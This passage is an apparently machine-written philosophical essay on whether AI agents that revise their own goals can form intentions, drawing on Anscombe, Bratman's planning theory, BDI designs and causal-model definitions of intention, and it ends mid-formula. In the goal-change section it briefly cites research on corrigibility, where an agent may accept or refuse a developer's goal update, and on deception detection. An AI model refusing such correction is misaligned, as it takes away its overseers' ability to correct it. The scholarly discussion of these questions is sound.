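# Can an AI system that revises its own goals form intentions?

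## What an intention is and what it means for a machine to change its goals

To intend something is to be settled on doing it. People often form intentions, mostly without noticing, and both moral judgement and criminal law depend heavily on them. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now plan and carry out long tasks, changing their plans as they go. So philosophers and computer scientists have begun to ask whether such a system can intend anything, and what would happen to its intentions if it could also change its own goals.

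An office delivery robot is carrying a parcel to room 12. Its software has compared the waiting jobs, picked this one, planned a route and started the motors. Halfway down the corridor, the robot receives a message that a visitor on the third floor needs an inhaler from the front desk. It could carry on, turn round, or stop and compare the two jobs. At that moment, its many internal states include a map, an estimate of its own position, a score for each job, a forecast of arrival times and a memory entry marking room 12 as the current task. Which of these, if any, is an intention?

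### Being settled, and what falls short of it

The robot's job scores are the nearest thing it has to desires, but a case in Mele's (2005) encyclopedia entry *Intention* counts against treating desires as intentions. Ed has been insulted and wants to hit back more than he wants to hold off. He also infers from his past behaviour that he probably will hit back. But he has moral qualms and is still deliberating, so he is not yet settled on either course and does not intend to hit back. When he makes up his mind he becomes settled, though, as Mele adds, not necessarily irrevocably.

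The same thing can happen in the corridor. Suppose the inhaler now has the higher score, and a forecasting module puts the chance that the robot will turn round at 90 percent. While the software is still comparing the jobs, neither number is an intention. The memory entry for room 12 is a better candidate, provided it has effects such as ending the comparison and guiding what the robot does next. Some philosophers disagree. They still hope to explain intentions as combinations of desires and beliefs about means, and on their view the right arrangement of scores and forecasts might be enough for an intention.

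Intending to do something depends partly on what one believes. Hardly anyone would say that a person intends to win the lottery if she puts her odds at one in a million, however badly she wants to win. Philosophers disagree about how much belief is required. Some say that a person must believe she will probably do what she intends, others only that she must not believe she probably won't. Mele cautiously concludes that nobody can intend to do what they are convinced they will not do. If that is right, a robot whose map shows room 12 bricked up cannot intend to deliver there, whatever its task entry contains.

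The same words can express a prediction or an intention. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". This is a prediction if the student backs it up with "I've failed every other one", and an expression of intention if she backs it up with a wish to annoy her parents. To tell which kind of statement the robot is making when its screen shows "Arriving at room 12 at 10:40", one would have to know whether the line rests on traffic data or on a reason for going.

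Having a goal requires less than having an intention. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) are willing to count a robotic vacuum cleaner as a modest sort of agent, since it learns a map of the room and switches itself on when dust builds up. It pursues a goal, but nothing in that description requires it to settle a question. The delivery robot has the goal of delivering parcels for as long as it runs. Its intention, if it has one, is about a particular parcel and settles a question that the goal leaves open.

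*Intentionality* is different from intention, despite the name. Philosophers use the word for the property a state has of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and the picture of a mind aiming at objects like a bow at targets. Beliefs, hopes, fears and intentions all have this property. The robot's map also seems to be about something, namely the corridors, but it is not an intention to go anywhere. Whether the map's meaning is its own or comes from the engineers is a separate dispute.

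The adjective "intentional" covers both ideas, which causes much confusion. When List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, asks whether AI systems can be intentional agents, he means agents that act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The robot could meet that definition without ever being settled on anything. List's method is still useful here. He borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the test of whether treating a system as an agent explains it well, though he thinks many readers will find Dennett's own version too dependent on the observer. We can similarly ask whether an account of the robot that mentioned its scores and its map, but not its being settled on room 12, would explain its movements any less well.

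### Acting later, acting now, and acting with an aim

At nine o'clock the robot accepts a delivery for three in the afternoon. If it intends anything then, it has an intention to act later. When it rolls down the corridor, it may be doing so intentionally, and it may be doing so with the intention of reaching room 12. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe opened *Intention* (1957) by distinguishing these three uses of the word, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) presents finding what unites them as the main task of the field.

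Most philosophers now start from intention as a state of mind and use it to explain intentional action. Some of Anscombe's followers hold instead that to intend something is already to be in the course of doing it, however little one has done so far. If an intention is a state of mind, an engineer can hope to find it in a robot's memory, whereas Anscombe thought that inquiry should begin with what the agent actually does. Her followers have some trouble with a robot that is parked at its charger at nine o'clock with a job scheduled for the afternoon, since it is hard to name anything the robot is in the middle of doing. They can reply that progress towards an action may be very slight, and the dispute is still open.

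### Anscombe's "Why?" and knowing without looking

Anscombe's best-known example is a man working a pump handle. He is moving his arm up and down, pumping water and topping up a house's water supply. The water contains poison, so he is also poisoning the people inside. He may also be clicking out a rhythm and casting an odd shadow on a rock. All of these descriptions are true, but his action is intentional under only some of them.

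Anscombe sorts these descriptions by asking "Why are you doing that?" in the sense that calls for a reason. If the agent answers "I didn't know I was", the question doesn't apply, and the act is not intentional under that description. The question does apply if the agent gives an aim, a past wrong to avenge, or even "no particular reason". The descriptions under which an act is intentional often form a chain, as when the man moves his arm because he is pumping, and pumps because he is filling the tank. Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. If the man knows about the poison but says he was only doing his job, Anscombe puts his answer outside the range that marks an act as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention still counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, but without intending to.

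The robot's trip also has many true descriptions. The robot is turning its wheels, carrying a parcel to room 12, wearing down the carpet and, since the parcel holds a dismissal letter, bringing someone the news that she has lost her job. Its action is surely not intentional under that last description. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *G. E. M. Anscombe (1919—2001)* makes the same point with a baby whose hand rings the bell at the New York Stock Exchange. The baby might intend to ring the bell, but it cannot intend to open the day's trading, because it doesn't know that trading exists.

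Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. Someone who gets up for a glass of water knows she is heading for the kitchen without inferring it from the movement of her legs. Anscombe called this *practical knowledge*, and it is the part of her account that is hardest for a machine to satisfy.

The robot's log file contains the line "10:32, proceeding to room 12", which looks like a report of what the robot is doing. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with the list made by a detective who follows him round the shops. If both lists have butter but the man bought margarine, his mistake is in what he bought, while the detective's is in what he wrote. The log is like the detective's list, because engineers correct it when it fails to match the robot's movements. A system that reads its log to find out what it is doing therefore knows this by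 observation, if it knows it at all.

A printed explanation is little better as evidence of an intention. Asked why it turned left, the robot might print "Because room 12 is waiting for a parcel". If a second program, given the same log, would print the same sentence, then the sentence shows only what any observer could infer. Biggs (2018), in *Non-human intention and meaning-making*, observes that saying "I meant to do that" afterwards does not make it so, for people or for robots. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency* (2025), go much further, claiming that AI systems' explanations only simulate giving reasons, because the systems are not conscious and take no part in the social life that gives reasons their meaning. That may be true, but they assert the lack of consciousness more than they argue for it.

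In the robot's favor, its task entry is much more like the shopping list than the detective's list. If the entry lists room 12 and the robot ends up at room 14, the mistake is in the driving. And if the same entry both steers the wheels and produces the words on the screen, those words don't depend on observing the wheels. Anscombe's test does not settle whether this amounts to knowledge, or whether the robot is the kind of thing that can know anything.

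The test is also in dispute. A man pressing hard to make ten carbon copies at once may be making ten intentionally without knowing whether the tenth has come through. Speaks adds the case of a self-deceived person who acts intentionally but is wrong about why. The paper *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* keeps Anscombe's notion of practical knowledge but denies that it must always be free of observation. So a machine that failed the test might still intend something.

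### Plans, instrumental goals and final goals

"The robot changed its goal" can mean at least three things: the robot changed an instrumental goal, a terminal goal, or a plan for reaching either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, a 2026 paper on what it means to control AI, draws the standard distinction between instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as means to something else, and terminal or final goals, which it pursues for their own sake.

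| What the robot drops | Example | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| A plan | It takes the other lift, or fetches the inhaler first and comes back | Getting this parcel to room 12 |
| An instrumental goal | It learns that the recipient has left the company and gives up on room 12 | Getting people the things they need |
| A final goal | It stops pursuing deliveries for their own sake and takes up keeping the corridors quiet | Possibly nothing that explains the change |

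The urgent message need not change the robot's final goal, because fetching the inhaler first serves the same purpose as the trip to room 12. The robot can also keep its intention to deliver the parcel if it changes route or is delayed, but not if it gives up on room 12 for good. Machines have long been able to make small changes like these. Biggs was already describing robots that revise their intermediate objectives in 2018, and he thought they should normally adapt no further. The hard philosophical cases are those in which a machine changes its final goals.

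### Changes from inside and from outside

It also matters who makes the change. Suppose a technician replaces a robot's goal "deliver parcels" with "patrol the building". The robot has a new final goal, but it has not revised anything. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on building agents that accept correction, formalizes this kind of change. It defines a goal as a pair *G* = (*R*, *γ*), where *R* is the reward function that scores what happens and *γ* is the discount factor that fixes how much later rewards count. A new route to room 12 changes neither *R* nor *γ*, so it does not change the goal. The state of the world includes the physical storage of the agent's goal, so a developer's update moves the world from a state *s*<sub>*G*</sub> to a state *s*<sub>*G*′</sub> that is the same except for the goal.

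An agent of this kind may be able to accept or refuse the update. This is a halfway case, because the developer still writes the new goal. Goal revision in the strict sense requires the agent to arrive at the new final goal through its own reasoning.

According to Chai and Railton, people still mostly set the end goals of AI agents, while the agents form sub-goals and plans. Nothing in the idea of agency requires this, since humans and other animals modify their end goals too. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design with five layers of goals, from top to bottom: a fixed safety constitution, a founding mission, the owner's goal, an improvement objective drawn from experience, and the current task. The agent may adopt a new subgoal by itself if it stays within set limits, adds no permissions, is reversible, and has a measurable test of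 success and a limit on time or budget. The agent may not revise its final goal unsupervised, and changing the founding mission requires the owner's approval.

### How a language model agent works

Many of the newest agents run on a language model, and the delivery robot could too. A language model is a neural network whose *weights*, the numbers adjusted in training, normally stay fixed while it works. It takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. To make an agent, programmers put the model in a loop. An ordinary program gives it a text history containing its instructions, the task and everything that has happened so far. The model's output can include a request to use a tool, for instance to drive to room 12 or look up a calendar. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the history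 and calls the model again. Because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, many agents also save notes to a file and read them later. Each running copy, with its own history, is an *instance*, and many instances can share the same weights.

Such an agent's goals could change in several places. A new line in the history might replace the plan, or an instance might rewrite a note that later instances will follow. Retraining alters the weights, and that change usually comes from the company.

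Much of this is in plain English, but the text alone doesn't establish what the agent intends. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical theories, though it grants that they might not on a theory tied closely to human psychology. But belief and desire were not enough to give Ed an intention. A note reading "parcel to room 12 first" is an intention only if it governs what the agent later does, and a model can write such a note and then ignore it.

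Finding a language model's goals is harder than finding an animal's. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can safely guess at an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, whereas researchers still dispute what drives a language model has, if any. When a model only converses, there is also no firm line between what it does and what it says, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no separate behaviour to show which statement it holds to. When a model controls a robot, there is at least some separate behaviour to check, such as whether the parcel goes to room 12.

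### Where the positions part

People who disagree about whether the robot intends anything usually disagree about what an intention requires. Some think a state counts as being settled on an action because of the role it plays. In the planning theory of the American philosopher Michael Bratman, for example, intentions are commitments that hold plans together over time. On this view, we need to ask whether the robot's task entry plays that role, and how firmly it must hold when the message about the inhaler comes in. Others think it is enough that a system acts for the sake of an outcome it predicts. A third group requires far more, and denies that a machine with nothing at stake can intend anything.

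People also disagree about final goals. Some hold that an agent that can't change the final goal its makers gave it has no intentions of its own. Others hold that a rational agent would never change its final goal, because doing so would serve that goal badly. Both views can be true only if an agent can need the ability to change its final goal without ever having a reason to use it. Language model agents raise further disputes about whether anything inside them functions as an intention, whether that intention would belong to the weights or to a single instance, and who is responsible when the inhaler arrives too late.

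## Intention as commitment to a plan

People and real robots can't compare every option in an instant, so they have reason to settle some things in advance. Bratman (1987) built a theory of intention around this limit in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. If the delivery robot could instantly compare every job and every route, it would have little reason to settle anything in advance, because it could work out the best turn at each junction.

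### Why agents settle things early

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for deciding before one has to. Deliberation takes time, which is often short when the moment to act arrives, so deciding early lets agents act on careful thought they did beforehand. Agents also have to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. If the robot is settled on reaching room 12 at 10:40, the recipient can wait at her desk and the scheduling software can book another job for 10:45. Neither could rely on the robot's job scores, which may change from minute to minute.

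Most useful plans are partial. In Bratman's example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but hasn't decided how to get to the airport. Because he intends to fly, he has to work out how to get there. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. His plans leave him with a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he uses his desires and beliefs to compare the two on speed, convenience and cost.

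For plans to work like this, they must meet two demands. *Consistency* requires that the agent could carry out all its plans together if its beliefs were true. *Means-end coherence* requires the agent to add the necessary means to each plan by the time it believes it needs them. A robot that intends to be on another floor by 10:40 but still hasn't chosen a way up at 10:39 fails on means-end coherence, even if nothing in its plans conflicts. Bratman adds that an intention normally controls conduct once the agent sees that the time has come, and that it resists reconsideration, though how strongly it should resist is a separate question.

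Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues from the demand for consistency that a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two video games at once, aiming at one target with each hand. She knows that the machines are linked so that she can't hit both targets, but trying for both improves her chances of hitting one. This is sensible, yet if she intended to hit each target, her intentions would be inconsistent with her beliefs. Bratman concludes that she intends only to try for each, though if she hits one, she does so intentionally. A robot that calls two lifts, meaning to board whichever comes first, is in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intention, Hugh McCann objected that this account multiplies intention-like states. He held that the player does intend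 both hits, and that good reasons can outweigh the demand for consistency.

The same entry explains why Bratman doesn't treat an intention as one more reason to act. Suppose that settling on room 12 added five points to that job's score. A rival job with a high enough score could still displace it, so the intention would be too weak. It would also be too strong, because the extra points could make a foolish decision the right one. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. On Bratman's view, the intention adds no points but shapes which options the agent weighs. Critics reply that this shows only that certain habits of thought are useful to have, even on occasions when they lead to the wrong act. Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny go further and regard the special demands on intentions as a myth, holding that there are only the reasons for doing one thing or another.

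### Whether beliefs and desires could do the same work

Bratman thinks that intentions are states of mind in their own right. One reason he gives is that a person can rationally have conflicting desires but not conflicting intentions. He can want to play basketball today and also want to finish his paper today, knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. People also settle on one of two options that attract them equally. If two lifts are equally fast and the robot picks the left one, it then plans around the left lift, even though its scores for the two haven't changed.

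Reductionists, who build intentions out of beliefs and desires, disagree about how to do it. On Michael Ridge's account, someone who intends to go to the library wants to go and also wants not to deliberate about it any more unless relevant news arrives. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, is also a reductionist but rejects the second desire. Desires direct attention to whatever bears on them, so a person who wanted not to deliberate would keep watching her thoughts for signs that she had started again, whereas people usually just stop deliberating. A person with an idle afternoon might also not mind reconsidering the trip and still intend to go.

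Sinhababu's alternative is that an intention is a desire accompanied by certain beliefs and a readiness to act. The agent believes that a certain situation will arise and that doing something in it would make the desired outcome more likely. If she came to believe that the situation had arrived, she would begin without further practical reasoning. Her beliefs about her own future rule out conflicting plans. If she expects to be at the library at noon, she won't plan to be elsewhere then, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull at noon. Sinhababu also thinks it needs little explanation that people don't keep reconsidering their intentions, since they don't keep reconsidering most of their beliefs either.

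David Velleman takes an intention to be a kind of belief. It is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment, and that the agent has partly because she wants it fulfilled. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this view easily explains how people can plan around their intentions and why those intentions must be consistent. Both are harder to explain on Bratman's view, which allows people to intend things without believing that they will succeed. But Velleman thinks people live up to their expectations of themselves because of a general desire for self-knowledge. Bratman objects that the same desire should make someone who expects to trip over a step trip.

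The case of the two equal lifts remains awkward for reductionists. If they say that what changed was a belief, since the robot now expects to take the left lift, they still have to explain where that expectation came from, and the obvious source is that the robot has picked the left lift. Whether human intentions reduce to beliefs and desires is still an open question, but it matters less for machines, because an engineer can build a separate store for intentions. Sinhababu himself grants that an artificial intelligence could have intentions that aren't made of beliefs and desires. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, thinks that the reduction hardly matters for design, so long as intentions and mere desires play different roles in the system.

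### How the theory became a machine design

Bratman worked out such a system with two computer scientists, David Israel and Martha Pollack. In the 1980s, AI planning programs searched for a sequence of steps to a given goal, usually on the assumption that the world would not change in the meantime. Decision theory explained how to weigh a given set of options, but not where the options came from. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) combined planning with weighing options in a design now known as IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). IRMA is a belief-desire-intention (BDI) system. In *Planning Agents*, the philosopher John Pollock classifies his own OSCAR system as BDI too, and names PRS, from 1987, as the first BDI design to be implemented.

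IRMA has four stores, which hold the agent's beliefs, its desires, the plans it has adopted, and a *plan library* of recipes for achieving various effects. A recipe for using the goods lift is only a belief about how to get upstairs. It becomes part of what the agent intends when the agent adopts it.

Suppose that at 10:30 the delivery robot adopts the plan of getting the parcel to room 12, one floor up, by 10:40. The plan doesn't specify a route, so a process called the *means-end reasoner* searches the library and proposes the passenger lift, the goods lift and a long ramp. A *compatibility filter* checks these options against the robot's existing plans. The robot has already committed to leaving the goods lift free for the caterers until 10:45, so the filter rejects that option. *Deliberation* then weighs the other two using the robot's beliefs and desires, and selects the passenger lift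 because it is faster. Taking that lift is now an intention within the larger plan, and the robot has a smaller problem to solve, such as where to wait.

The *opportunity analyser* proposes other options in response to changes in the world. Suppose the robot receives a request to collect an empty box from room 11, next door. This serves none of its existing plans but doesn't conflict with them, so it passes the filter and the robot deliberates about it. Then the message about the inhaler arrives. Fetching it now would mean missing 10:40, so the filter would normally discard this option. But the designers have also given the robot a *filter override*, a list of conditions under which it considers an incompatible option anyway, and a medical need is on the list. The robot therefore weighs fetching the inhaler against delivering the parcel. It may still choose the parcel, perhaps because another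 robot is closer to the front desk. If the message had asked for a stapler instead, the filter would have discarded the option without deliberation, because the override doesn't cover it.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less computing than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it might check only for overlaps in time and place. A filter this simple will make mistakes. It is "leaky" when it lets conflicting options through and "clogged" when it blocks compatible ones. The override must not be too sensitive or too insensitive. Pollack and others later studied this problem in a simulated world called Tileworld.

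### A definition that includes giving up

IRMA describes the parts of a planning agent but doesn't define what it is for one to intend something. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, supplied a definition in formal logic. Its main idea is the *persistent goal*. An agent *x* has *p* as a persistent goal if it wants *p* to be true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* has come true or that *p* never will:

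GOAL(*x*, later *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, later *p*))

Here □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true, and BEFORE(*a*, *b*) means that if *b* ever happens, *a* happens first. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent fanatically committed. A more relaxed version also lets the agent drop the goal once it believes that *q*, its reason for having the goal, is false. To intend an action is then to have the persistent goal of having done it right after believing that one was about to. The belief requirement rules out accidents, so if the robot's brakes fail and it rolls into room 12, it hasn't carried out its intention.

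Cohen and Levesque define an agent's commitment to a goal partly by the conditions under which it can drop that goal. If the robot learns that the recipient has left the company, it no longer has a reason to go to room 12 and can abandon the delivery without having been any less committed. But if it abandons the delivery because another job now scores two points higher, it was never committed in this sense.

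The inhaler is a harder case. If the robot only postpones the parcel, its goal persists and there is no difficulty. But if it abandons the parcel while delivery is still possible and the recipient still wants it, then it intended to deliver the parcel only if its reason *q* already included something like "and nothing more urgent comes up". Adding such a condition saves the definition, but with a *q* as broad as "and this is still the highest-scoring job", even a robot that changes its mind every minute counts as committed. The formula doesn't specify which reasons are acceptable, so the theorist has to decide.

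A committed agent drops an instrumental goal when it no longer serves its purpose. A final goal doesn't rest on a further purpose, so there is no obvious *q* whose failure would release the agent from it. If the final goal is also open-ended, like keeping the corridors quiet, the agent may never believe it achieved or impossible. The definition therefore gives the agent no obvious way to drop such a goal, if the agent holds it as a persistent goal at all. But if the robot did somehow replace its final goal, any intentions that depended on the old one would lose their *q*, and the robot could drop them in an orderly way.

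Cohen and Levesque tried to capture Bratman's theory, but their definition in a sense reduces intention to goals and beliefs over time. Rao and Georgeff went back to treating intention as a basic state alongside goals and beliefs.

### Whether an entry in memory is an intention

A memory field that doesn't affect behavior is not an intention, and neither is a note that a language model writes and then ignores. Bratman made a related distinction in a 1984 footnote between a plan as an abstract structure, which might describe what many people have in mind, and the state of having a plan. Only someone in that state intends anything. The stored words "parcel to room 12" are at most a plan in the abstract sense until the robot adopts them.

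Bratman explains what it is to be in that state by describing a network of "regularities and norms". We can test the regularities by changing the entry from room 12 to room 14 and seeing whether the robot looks for a different route, ignores different options and rearranges its later jobs. If it does, and if it sticks to the new entry through small changes in the scores, the entry plays the part that an intention plays in a person, even if it has an arbitrary label such as "task_07".

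It is harder to say whether the norms on intention apply to the robot. A person who intends two incompatible things has made a mistake by standards that apply to her. It isn't obvious that a robot whose plan store contains two incompatible deliveries is irrational in this way and not just faulty. Millgram, in a review of Bratman's *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, reads Bratman as making such requirements part of what a plan is, so that anyone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to abandon it and must work out its details when the time comes. IRMA does enforce these requirements on its plans, since the filter rejects conflicts and the means-end reasoner has to find means in time.

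But Bratman originally defended the requirements by arguing that they help agents get what they rationally want. If the robot doesn't want anything, they help only its owners. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) he was still asking why these are norms of rationality, and whether a planning agent would stand by them on reflection. IRMA can't reflect in that way. The 1988 paper comes closest in a footnote, which suggests that an agent might adjust its own override if it noticed that it was deliberating fruitlessly. Bratman's 1992 paper also treats the rationality of reflective planners "like us" and the design of a machine planner as separate projects, which may call for different rules.

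Engineers count a state as an intention if it plays the right role in planning. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe beliefs, desires and intentions simply as the states that carry a system's information, motivation and deliberation. A philosopher who accepts this standard should say that a working IRMA robot intends to deliver the parcel. Otherwise, the philosopher has to explain what else an intention requires, which can't be determined from the planning roles alone.

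### The objection from reinforcement learning

A 2026 conference paper, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, questions whether planning has the structure that Bratman describes. It starts from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns the value of actions from their results. In the *model-based* kind, the agent also learns a model of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It plans by simulating possible sequences of actions with this model and calculating what to expect from each. On the paper's reading, Bratman holds that forming an intention comes before planning, ends deliberation, and shifts the agent's thinking from ends to means. If planning is simulation, planning is itself deliberation, and the agent chooses ends and means together.

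Suppose delivering the parcel is worth 10 points, with a 90 percent chance of success, and fetching the inhaler is worth 15. The visitor is on the third floor, and the only lift that goes there works half the time. The parcel is then worth 9 points on average and the inhaler 7.5, so the robot goes to room 12. If an engineer raises the lift's reliability to 80 percent, the inhaler's average value rises to 12 and the robot turns round, changing its end because of a fact about the means. People seem to reason like this too. In experiments where a first choice affects which options come next, participants' first choices depend on the later rewards and the chances of reaching them.

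A planning theorist can accept most of this. Bratman doesn't say that people choose ends without thinking about means, and an agent can reach an intention by simulation. His theory requires that the question of what to do then stays closed by default. The experiments hardly test that, because participants act on their first choice at once. A better test would make them choose, wait, and then come across a slightly better alternative before they could act.

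Simulation also takes computation. Bratman and colleagues concede that an agent with unlimited computing power might work out the best action afresh at every instant. Cariani quotes a similar concession by Pollack and Marc Ringuette, that a separate filter may be redundant if deliberation is extremely simple. But simulation soon becomes complex, since five choices at each of ten junctions give nearly ten million sequences. A real robot can simulate only some of them, and if it leaves out the rest because of what it has already chosen, the earlier choice is acting as a filter.

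Reinforcement learning has a device that resembles commitment. The paper mentions *options*, which bundle many small movements into a single choice, such as getting a drink. In the standard definition, an option includes a rule for when it ends. A robot that runs "deliver to room 12" until that rule applies has something much like a persistent goal with conditions for dropping it. The resemblance disappears if the robot's software compares the option with every alternative at each step.

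The objection does refute the idea that agents always choose an end before looking for means. It also forces planning theorists to accept an odd result. In a small building, a robot with a fast enough processor could deliver every parcel on time by recalculating everything at every junction, but on Bratman's theory it would never have intended to deliver any of them.

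## Intention as acting for the sake of a predicted outcome

On a rival account, an agent intends an outcome when it chooses an act because its own model of the world predicts that the act will bring the outcome about. The fast robot therefore does intend its deliveries. It turns left because its model predicts that turning left will get the parcel to room 12, and this counts as intending the delivery even though the robot will work everything out again at the next junction. This account fits one of Anscombe's three uses of "intention", acting with an aim, much better than it fits another, intending to act later.

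The legal philosopher Antony Duff gave a short version of this account in 1990, which *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies to machines. An agent acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if it wants the outcome, believes that the act might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. The agent doesn't need a plan. The difficulty is in determining which beliefs it acts on. For example, a robot may correctly predict that its trip will both deliver a parcel and disturb a meeting, and a theory of intention has to explain which of these predictions it acts on. In the formal theories, this depends on whether the robot would still make the trip if the effect were certain to happen anyway.

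### A causal model of one trip

A *causal model* is a set of variables and equations for how some of them depend on others. Suppose the robot has to pass a meeting to reach room 12, and its motors are loud enough to disturb the meeting. A model of this case has four variables. *D* is the robot's decision, 1 if it goes and 0 if it stays at its charger. *P* is 1 if the parcel arrives, and *M* is 1 if the noise disturbs the meeting. *U* is *utility*, a number for how good the result is by the robot's own scoring.

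In a diagram, *D* would be a square on the left, *P* and *M* two circles in the middle, and *U* a diamond on the right. Arrows run from *D* to *P* and *M*, and from each of those to *U*. One more arrow runs straight from *D* to *U*, because the trip uses up battery charge. The equations are:

*P* = *D*, *M* = *D*, *U* = 10*P* − 2*M* − *D*

A delivery adds 10 points, disturbing a meeting subtracts 2 and making the trip subtracts 1. Going scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 and staying scores 0, so the robot goes.

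What makes the model causal is that it allows *interventions*. To intervene on a variable is to delete its equation and put a fixed value in its place, leaving the other equations alone. If a colleague is bringing the parcel up in any case, *P* = 1 replaces *P* = *D*, while *M* still depends on the robot. With this device we can work out what the robot would do if either effect were certain:

| | Robot goes | Robot stays |
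|---|---|---|
| As things are | 7 | 0 |
| Parcel certain to arrive anyway | 7 | 10 |
| Meeting certain to suffer the noise anyway | 7 | −2 |

If the parcel were certain to arrive whether or not the robot went, the robot would do better to stay, so it was going for the sake of the parcel. If the noise were certain either way, the robot would still go. It therefore foresaw the noise without intending it, even though it was completely sure that going would lead to both.

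Real agents are rarely that sure. A fuller model has background variables for whatever the agent can't control, such as whether the lift works. A *setting* is one complete assignment of values to these variables. The agent gives each setting a probability, and the *expected utility* of an act is its average utility over the settings, weighted by those probabilities. An agent's *subjective causal model* represents what the agent believes its actions lead to, and it may be false.

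### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns this test into a definition. One of the paper's examples shows why the test can't be applied to each effect separately. Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wants them both dead. Each death is worth 50 points to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If he puts the chance of jail at 10 percent, the expected value of planting the bomb is 50 + 50 − 20 = 80.

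If Rufus were certain to die of a heart attack, leaving the bomb at home would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant it. The same goes for Sibella. Taken singly, then, neither death passes the test, and Louis would seem to intend neither. Only if both were certain to die would he stay at home, with 100 points against 80. So the definition looks for the smallest *set* of effects that would remove his reason to act. In slightly simplified notation, an agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables **O** if there is a set **O**′ that contains **O**, such that

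EU(*a*) ≤ max<sub>*a*′ ∈ REF(*a*)</sub> EU(*a*′ with **O**′ ← **o**′<sub>*a*</sub>)

and no smaller part of **O**′ has this property. EU is expected utility, and **O**′ ← **o**′<sub>*a*</sub> means that an intervention holds the variables in **O**′ at the values *a* would have given them. REF(*a*) is a *reference set* of alternatives to *a*. In words, some alternative would have been at least as good if these effects had come about anyway, and every effect in the set is needed for that to be true.

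Under this definition, what an agent intends depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Suppose the robot takes the left of two equally fast lifts, and the reference set includes the right one. The right lift is just as good with nothing held fixed, so the smallest set is empty and the robot intends nothing by taking the left lift. If the only alternative is staying at the charger, the robot intends to deliver the parcel. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar case, in which a philanthropist values schools and clinics equally and funds a programme with five schools and four clinics over one with two schools and five clinics. If the five schools were certain anyway, he would switch programmes, but if the four clinics were certain, he would not. He therefore intends only the schools when the alternative is the other programme, but both schools and clinics when the alternative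 is doing nothing, and the second answer is surely the right one. They suggest that the reference set should usually contain a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes the action that society regards as the moral one. This gives sensible results, but what the agent intends then depends partly on which alternatives the person applying the definition chooses.

Whether an agent intends an outcome also depends on which variables the model contains. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man and stop before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the collision but not the death. If it has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this and think the single variable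 is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The answer then depends on which distinctions the agent itself draws. We can ask a person about this, but it is much less clear what would settle it for a machine.

### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the particular result. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon didn't intend that. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a further definition, under which an agent intends to *bring about* a result if it intends to affect the variable, considers the result possible, and expects no other possible value of that variable to be better.

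In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in this addition. They describe a recommender algorithm that earns reward when a user watches what it suggests. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app still running, which earns the algorithm even more. The algorithm has no influence over when the user falls asleep, but it does intend to affect whether the user watches, it considers sleep possible, and sleep is the best result available. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore wrongly implies that the algorithm intends the user to "watch" by falling asleep and does not intend the ordinary watching that its recommendations produce.

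Ward and colleagues repair the definition by tying intention to particular outcomes in particular settings. They also replace the single act with a *policy* π, a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent might observe. An agent following π intentionally causes the outcome of **O** in setting *e* if there are an alternative policy π̂, a set of variables **Y** that contains **O**, and a collection **W** of settings for each variable, with *e* among the settings for **O**, such that

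𝔼<sub>π</sub>[Σ*U*] ≤ 𝔼<sub>π̂</sub>[Σ*U*<sub>**Y**<sub>π|**W**</sub></sub>]

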